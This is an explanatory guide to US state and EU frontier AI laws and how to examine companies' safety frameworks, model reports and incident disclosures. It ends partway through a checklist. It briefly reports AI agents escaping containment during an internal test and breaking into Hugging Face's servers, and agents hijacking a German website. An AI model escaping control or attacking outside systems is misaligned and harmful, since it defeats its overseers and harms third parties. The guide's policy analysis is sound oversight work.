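# Scrutiny of AI companies' safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and whistleblower channels under frontier AI laws

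## What the laws require and who checks it

A frontier AI law regulates the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three American states have one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The European Union has similar rules in its AI Act, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

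These laws require a company to write down how it will keep its models from causing a catastrophe, publish a report with each new model, tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong and, in most of these jurisdictions, give its staff a way to report concerns. The company does not need a licence before it releases a model. How much protection these requirements give depends on whether somebody reads the documents and compares them with what the company did.

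### The four things to examine

A **safety framework** is a company's account, published on its website, of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write a framework, publish it and "comply with" it, which makes the company's own promises legally binding. The state did not, however, set a minimum for what those promises must contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, describes "a very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. This gives companies a somewhat perverse incentive to write vague frameworks, which leave them little to breach, rather than commit to precise thresholds that critics can hold them to.

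The **model report** is also public and comes out with each new model. Companies tend to call it a system card or model card, and the statute's term is "transparency report". In it, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report is required only when the company deploys the model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Even a powerful model requires no public report if only the company's own engineers use it.

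For those models, California requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In Europe, by contrast, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice give a fuller, confidential Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

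In California, a developer can redact its public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a document contains no redactions and no explanation of any, readers can fairly assume that the company is presenting it as complete.

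Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but these **incident reports** are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are the internal-use summaries. A journalist who asks for a particular company's filing can therefore expect a refusal. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor that aggregates the incidents and omits names.

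The **whistleblower channel** is the most private of the four. A large developer must let certain safety staff report dangers or violations to the company anonymously. It must update the person who reported every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer accused in the report. Nobody outside the company sees these disclosures unless an employee takes the matter further. A covered employee's report to the state is also exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of such reports.

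The public can therefore read the promises and the test summaries, but mostly cannot read the records of what went wrong.

### Which companies the laws cover

Coverage in the three states depends first on computing power. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model or has started to. In California and New York, the definition also covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to use that much computing power, so it can apply before the run is over. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

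*Catastrophic risk* is the term on which most of the duties hang, and it is narrower than it sounds. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, or use of, a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

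- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk is "catastrophic" under the statute only if it meets both parts of the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer by a policy think tank, wrongly lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which makes the law look far broader than it is. If a model breaks into a company's servers on its own, that is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the risk is not catastrophic if the foreseeable damage is $5 million. The definition also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, lawful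 activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

A company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $400 million last year, for example, is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a basic report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. The company must also report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers on its safety staff. It does not need a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, quarterly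 filings on internal use or an anonymous reporting channel. SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the Act's own fines would not apply to this company even if it ignored the duties it does have.

If the same company had $600 million in revenue, all the remaining duties would apply, along with the fines. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows from $400 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 stays in the lighter tier until 1 January 2028. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a laboratory with $400 million of its own revenue exceeds the threshold if its parent company has another $200 million.

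The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. By default, it treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk", and the regulator can also consider factors such as the model's parameter count, dataset size and whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but under none of the three state laws, regardless of its developer's revenue.

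The company knows how much computing power went into a model, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions, and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, which must publish a list of those that have filed. California's SB 53 provides for no such list, so anyone examining a company there must first work out whether the law applies to it.

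### The laws side by side

The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's amended RAISE Act, contained in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), both repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word. The laws differ in timing, recipients and a few additions.

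| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 |
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties for models with systemic risk, by default over 10^25 operations |
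| **Safety framework** | Public; large developers | Public, "in detail"; large developers | Public, from 2028; large developers | Goes to the AI Office, from signatories of the safety chapter |
| **Model report** | Public; risk summaries from large developers only | As in California | As in California, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form | Confidential Model Report, from signatories of the safety chapter |
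| **Incident report** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for "serious incidents", a wider term |
| **Whistleblower channel** | Anonymous internal channel; large developers | None in the Act | Confidential reporting channel | Through the EU's general whistleblower directive |
| **Who receives the confidential documents** | Cal OES; the attorney general for employees' reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office |

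New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A regulator could treat that difference in wording as significant, but no court has yet had a case that raised it. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on other laws.

The Illinois Act's requirements start in two stages. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state from that day. The framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The delay may matter little in practice for the framework, because a company that operates in California has had to publish one since the start of 2026. The audit requirement is new,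 and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it first among the features that set Illinois apart, alongside stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU column of the table depends on whether a company chooses to follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

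According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole Code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list has shrunk slightly since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) counted about 26 initial signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list of signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are still not on the Commission's list.

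A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta, which refused, has the same legal duties as Google, which signed, but has to show by other means that it meets them. Refusing makes compliance less convenient and predictable. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) said that companies that don't sign forgo the legal certainty that signatories get. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

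In Europe, Meta is harder than Google to examine from outside. Google has signed a public text that outsiders can compare with its conduct. Meta has not, so the AI Office has to judge whatever alternative Meta puts forward. An outsider would do better to start from the framework that California requires of any large frontier developer.

### How the laws came about

The documents predate the laws that require them. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but justified the law by saying that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

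California's first attempt went much further. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the scheme. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

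Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Newsom instead argued in his veto message that the bill covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was going. He added that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

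Governor Newsom's point about size is reasonable, but SB 53, which he later signed, did not adopt it. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue threshold. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, but left that risk to be addressed later.

What Newsom did do was convene a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. The report's comparison was with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes cancer and hid it. AI companies likewise know more about their products' dangers than anyone else, so the state should get that knowledge into the open. The approach became known as "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*,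 a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, explains the division of labour. The companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the claims. (It is a small world. One of the report's authors has since gone to work for Cal OES, and Cuéllar, another of them, is now at Anthropic.)

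SB 53 was supposed to put this into practice. On its way through the Legislature it lost a good deal of the verifying. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, came out.
- Assessments of risk from internal use went from public to confidential.
- Certain kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
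- The revenue line for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom signed what remained on 29 September 2025.

New York went through a similar process in less time. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred companies from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with language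 very close to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that includes the audits California had dropped.

The argument reopened a few days later after an incident at OpenAI. During an internal cybersecurity test, about 700 AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision) escaped containment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

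The first well-documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company fell outside California's reporting law, on the state's own reading. That is a problem whether or not the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the case. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have, and a former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Both claims are about a law that never took effect, and Wiener, who wrote both bills and was running for Congress, is not a neutral judge. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers a federal law.

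### Who does the examining, and what each can see

Only the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue a developer for a penalty under SB 53. His office may also receive disclosures directly from covered employees, the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which could give him the widest view of anyone in the state. He has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

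Cal OES receives incident reports and internal-use summaries. It must review every incident report from developers and may review those from the public. Within the agency, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. Cal OES can pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives it no power to inspect companies, so its knowledge depends heavily on what they choose to file.

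In New York, the office responsible is DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services. It will receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the large developers pay its costs. It can also write rules, which may add reporting or publication duties. According to a guide in the National Law Review, DIGIT's filing portal is already open, its guidance calls for internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the New York attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

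The New York State Senate's text exempts internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake made in adapting California's text. A journalist might challenge the exemption on this ground, though a court would probably read the clause as its drafters intended.

The AI Office in Brussels receives the confidential Model Reports and the reports of serious incidents. It also chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, meant to ensure that companies apply the Code coherently. On paper, the Office receives more information about each model than any American state does, but the public sees less of it.

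Journalists and watchdog groups work mainly from what companies publish, which they compare with earlier versions, the companies' conduct and what employees will tell them. Employees' accounts matter because little information has so far become public through official channels. Reuters, for example, tied OpenAI to a May 2026 incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. A watchdog group can file an incident report with Cal OES as a member of the public, or complain to the attorney general, but it cannot sue for a penalty under SB 53.

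Legislators know little more about whether companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan helped pass SB 53 and chairs the Assembly committee that handled it. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it.

Outside assessors, the specialist organisations that test models or investigate incidents, can examine a company more closely than anyone else. In California, they do so at the company's invitation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research nonprofits, to investigate, but limited them to 18 days of events. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the aftermath.

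The Illinois audit will change those terms for large developers from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, an auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The state receives only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

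## How to examine a safety framework

The safety framework is the place to start, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow what they wrote in it. Anyone with a web browser and enough time can do most of the work. The examiner checks that the framework covers everything the law requires, identifies which promises outsiders could see the company break, and then compares the text with the previous version.

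It is easy to pick up the wrong document, because a company like Anthropic, which makes Claude, has two. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws, and announced that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Most of the commentary discussed below is about the Responsible Scaling Policy, but a lawsuit over a broken commitment would probably have to rest on the Frontier Compliance Framework.

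### Checking that nothing is missing

Under the California Legislature's text, a framework must describe how the developer approaches ten things:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, according to the results;
- reviewing the results and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
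- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new model report;
- securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against tampering and theft;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing itself internally so that all of this happens;
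- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Omitting a required topic is the easiest breach for an outsider to prove, since the penalty clause covers a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. Internal use deserves particular care because the framework may be all the public ever reads about it.

The bar is low, though. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and one bland sentence might do.

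The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, sets further requirements for companies that signed it. A signatory must normally divide each serious risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company has to outline which safeguards each tier calls for, justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. It must also estimate when it will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over its decision to proceed. SB 53 requires thresholds, but it does not require them to be measurable, and it does not require forecasts.

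The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The public may get less, but an outsider can still compare whatever the company has published with the Code's list and ask about any gaps, though the AI Office's copy may cover them.

### Asking what would count as a breach

The most useful test of a promise is to ask what observation would show that the company had broken it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has good examples of promises that pass this test and some that fail.

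Anthropic's commitment that "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" passes this test. A Risk Report is Anthropic's public account of how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them anyway. If six months go by without a new one, anyone can show that Anthropic broke this commitment.

Anthropic also promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are dangerous. If two researchers spent a week on it, Anthropic could call that significant and a critic could call it negligible, and the text gives no way to decide who is right. The promise may be sincere, but no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

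*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. An examiner could then at least ask for the figures.

Some promises in a safety framework can be checked only with evidence from inside the company. Anthropic, for example, promises that if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Outsiders might notice a delay, or the lack of one, but to prove a breach they would need minutes, emails or a witness to show what Anthropic's executives believed about their competitors at the time. A journalist investigating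 a promise like this is better off looking for a source inside the company than rereading the policy.

A reader can also ask whether the checkable promises are the important ones. Publishing a report on time is good, but it matters much less than stopping a dangerous project. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies and found that most of them used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, where a reader would most want firm wording. It was also unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

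### Comparing versions

SB 53 allows a company to change its framework at any time, even to weaken its promises. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

The 30 days run from the modification, so a company could work under new rules for a month before the public can read them. The Act does not require the company to keep the old version online, so it is worth saving a copy of every framework one reads. An unchanged framework is weak evidence that a company skipped its yearly review, because the company can do the review, decide that no update is needed and publish nothing.

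The EU rules are stricter here as well. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the text. Signatories must also assess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if there are signs, such as a near miss, that the risks may no longer be acceptable. The assessment must cover any times the company did not follow its framework, and why. Of all the documents about a framework, this assessment is probably the most useful one for the AI Office to request.

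Small edits to a framework can matter as much as rewrites. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. That same month, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued in its changelog that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so the change made little difference to the risk. That may be right, but a reader who knew only that Anthropic had "activated ASL-3" would not know that the standard had just become easier to meet.

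xAI, the developer of Grok, made a bigger change. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose abilities on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The best-documented revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. But the policy had an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the second version. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger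 threshold without equivalent ones.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not keep up. Under the revision, they say, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Implied whenever safeguards fell short, with an exception for reckless rivals | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures |
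| **Protecting model weights from theft by states** | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| **Next threshold for automated AI research** | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| **Reporting** | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

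In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those results don't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial finishes only after more powerful models have come out. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged its own top security standard "currently not possible".

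All three rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have been so burdensome.

The critics' complaint is mostly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who writes as thezvi, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He gives it credit for saying so in advance, but concludes that the remaining commitments are statements of intent. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told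 him that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still answer for making a promise it was never going to be able to keep.

Williams and Freund were at first hostile to Anthropic's revision but became fairly positive, because Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place and its Risk Reports explain its decisions in a way that no other company's reports do. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

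People disagree about how much the old pledge was ever worth, but much less about whether the text got weaker on pausing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied pause commitments its biggest change.

The revision would have easily passed the 30-day test, because Anthropic published the new policy and a long explanation on the day it took effect. It is less clear that the test applied. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the policy in its ordinary sense and addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Anthropic probably has the stronger argument, since the Act's duties apply to the framework that a developer publishes to comply with it. If so, the legally relevant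 comparison is between successive versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework.

The justification itself has a gap. Anthropic's announcement never uses the word "pause". It describes "more realistic unilateral commitments", and a reader would need the old policy open alongside it to see what had gone. The changelog is no help, because the entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, whereas the entry for version 2.0 went through the changes one by one. Williams and Freund also noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared, along with references to cyber operations, with no explanation. (The Frontier Compliance Framework covers all of these, so the legal document is broader than the voluntary one in this respect.)

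When Anthropic introduced that framework in December, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. About two months later, it abandoned one of its own safety commitments, citing competition. It did so publicly, but the commitment was in a document that Anthropic had placed outside the law's scope.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, a little over five weeks after version 3.0. Anyone comparing a company's conduct with its policy therefore needs the version that applied on the day in question.

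### How researchers have scored the frameworks

An examiner can start from the 65 weighted criteria that Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, used to score twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones.

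The highest score was only 34%, for Anthropic. OpenAI came second with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. No company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies have had far less time to develop their practices than airlines have. It is better to compare the scores with what the companies could achieve by copying each other, because a company would find it hard to argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75% and the median is 20%.

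The study does not show whether independent raters would have reached the same scores. One researcher scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. That is a sensible way to produce consistent scores, but the description of the method includes no statistic on agreement between raters.

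Other organisations' rankings differ. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also rates companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also puts Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they scored only the text of the frameworks while the others also counted things like safety research and model reports. That explanation is plausible, and it means that a headline such as "Meta beats Google on safety" would be badly misleading.

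There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, led the earlier work that the benchmark comes from. The criteria reward a company for having a threshold, even if the threshold is far too high. The scores do not measure whether a company keeps its promises, which is the issue in the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it does not reflect the removal of the pause pledge.

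The overall percentages are therefore the least useful part of the study. The researchers also published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. An examiner who wants to know what a company has promised about internal audits, for example, can start there and then check the quotation against the current text. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar resource for Europe. It sets excerpts from companies' public documents beside each safety measure in the Code's third draft, but gives no scores.

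### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 gives companies a perverse incentive to make weaker commitments. A company that promises to stop at a defined threshold risks a fine of up to $1 million if it carries on, while one that promises only to consider stopping risks no fine. It is harder to show that companies have acted on this incentive than to show that it exists.

The vague language that Stelling and colleagues found is weak evidence for this, because most of it predates the law. Anthropic's two documents are better evidence. The researchers had to choose which one to score, and they chose the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic therefore gave the fuller account in the document that the state probably cannot enforce. This is only one company, and it has an innocent explanation: it wants to keep the policy focused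 on the gravest risks and meet its legal duties elsewhere.

The fine is also too small to explain much by itself. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that. A company's lawyers would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken its safety promises, and vague wording protects against that too.

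One reply from defenders of the law is that the ten required topics set a minimum. A company must say something about internal use and the security of its weights, though it can still say very little.

Another reply is that fixed rules would be worse. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular thresholds into a statute, but it doesn't justify accepting vague thresholds in companies' frameworks. The EU's Code requires measurable tiers and lets each company propose its own, and California could do the same. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing its law.

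A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The first ban also covers statements outside the framework, such as those in blog posts and interviews. If a chief executive tells reporters that the company will stop at a certain point, but the framework only commits it to consider stopping, the statement could be a violation. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. An honest promise that the company later abandons would probably be exempt, and a vague statement is hard to prove false.

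The remaining reply, public comparison, is the only one that deals with vagueness directly. If one company names a threshold and its rival writes only "as appropriate", readers can see the difference and ask the rival to explain it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But Anthropic dropped its pause pledge even though it had the top score and much of its reputation depended on the pledge. Embarrassment has some effect on these companies, but competition seems to affect them more.

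On balance, the objection is right about California. It is weaker in Europe, where a signatory whose tiers cannot be measured has broken its commitment. An examiner in California can still ask the company in writing what would count as breaking a vague clause. The company may refuse to answer, but if it does answer, SB 53 forbids it to mislead, because the reply is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

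## How to check a model report against the framework

A model report is a company's account of what it did about one model. An outsider can sometimes catch a broken promise by comparing the report with the safety framework, without inside information.

### What the report must contain

Under SB 53, a developer must publish the model report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The RAISE Act sets the same deadline in New York, according to the National Law Review guide. Both laws also require a report for a substantially modified version of an existing model.

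Before 2026, meeting the deadline was voluntary. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, Fortune (2025) could cite only voluntary promises that Google had made to governments. Google later published a six-page card and, Fortune reported, said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a version tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. SB 53 only partly addresses this concern, because each large developer explains in its own framework when a modification is big enough to need a new report.

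The California Legislature requires a large developer's model report to cover summaries of risk assessments and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework for that model. The second item is easy to overlook, but it lets an examiner compare the report with the framework. If the framework calls for a safeguard that the report never mentions, the company probably skipped the safeguard, decided that it did not apply, or left out something it was required to include. The examiner can reasonably ask the company which of these happened.

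The Act requires only summaries, though. It does not require test scores, pass marks or a description of methods, and it encourages, but does not require, companies to match industry best practice.

The rules on redaction have a similar weakness. A company that blacks out a detailed paragraph has to explain why, but it can avoid this by writing a vague paragraph instead, because then it has redacted nothing.

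Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must justify in a confidential Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable, and include samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and can omit anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive business information. EU officials can therefore check a score against some of the model's answers, which journalists usually can't do.

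### The check in four steps

1. **Find the risk level that the company assigned to the model.** There is usually one for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Copy the exact wording, because "has reached" and "may be approaching" can have different consequences.
2. **Find what the framework requires at that level.** Use the version in force on the release date, and write down every condition attached to the requirement.
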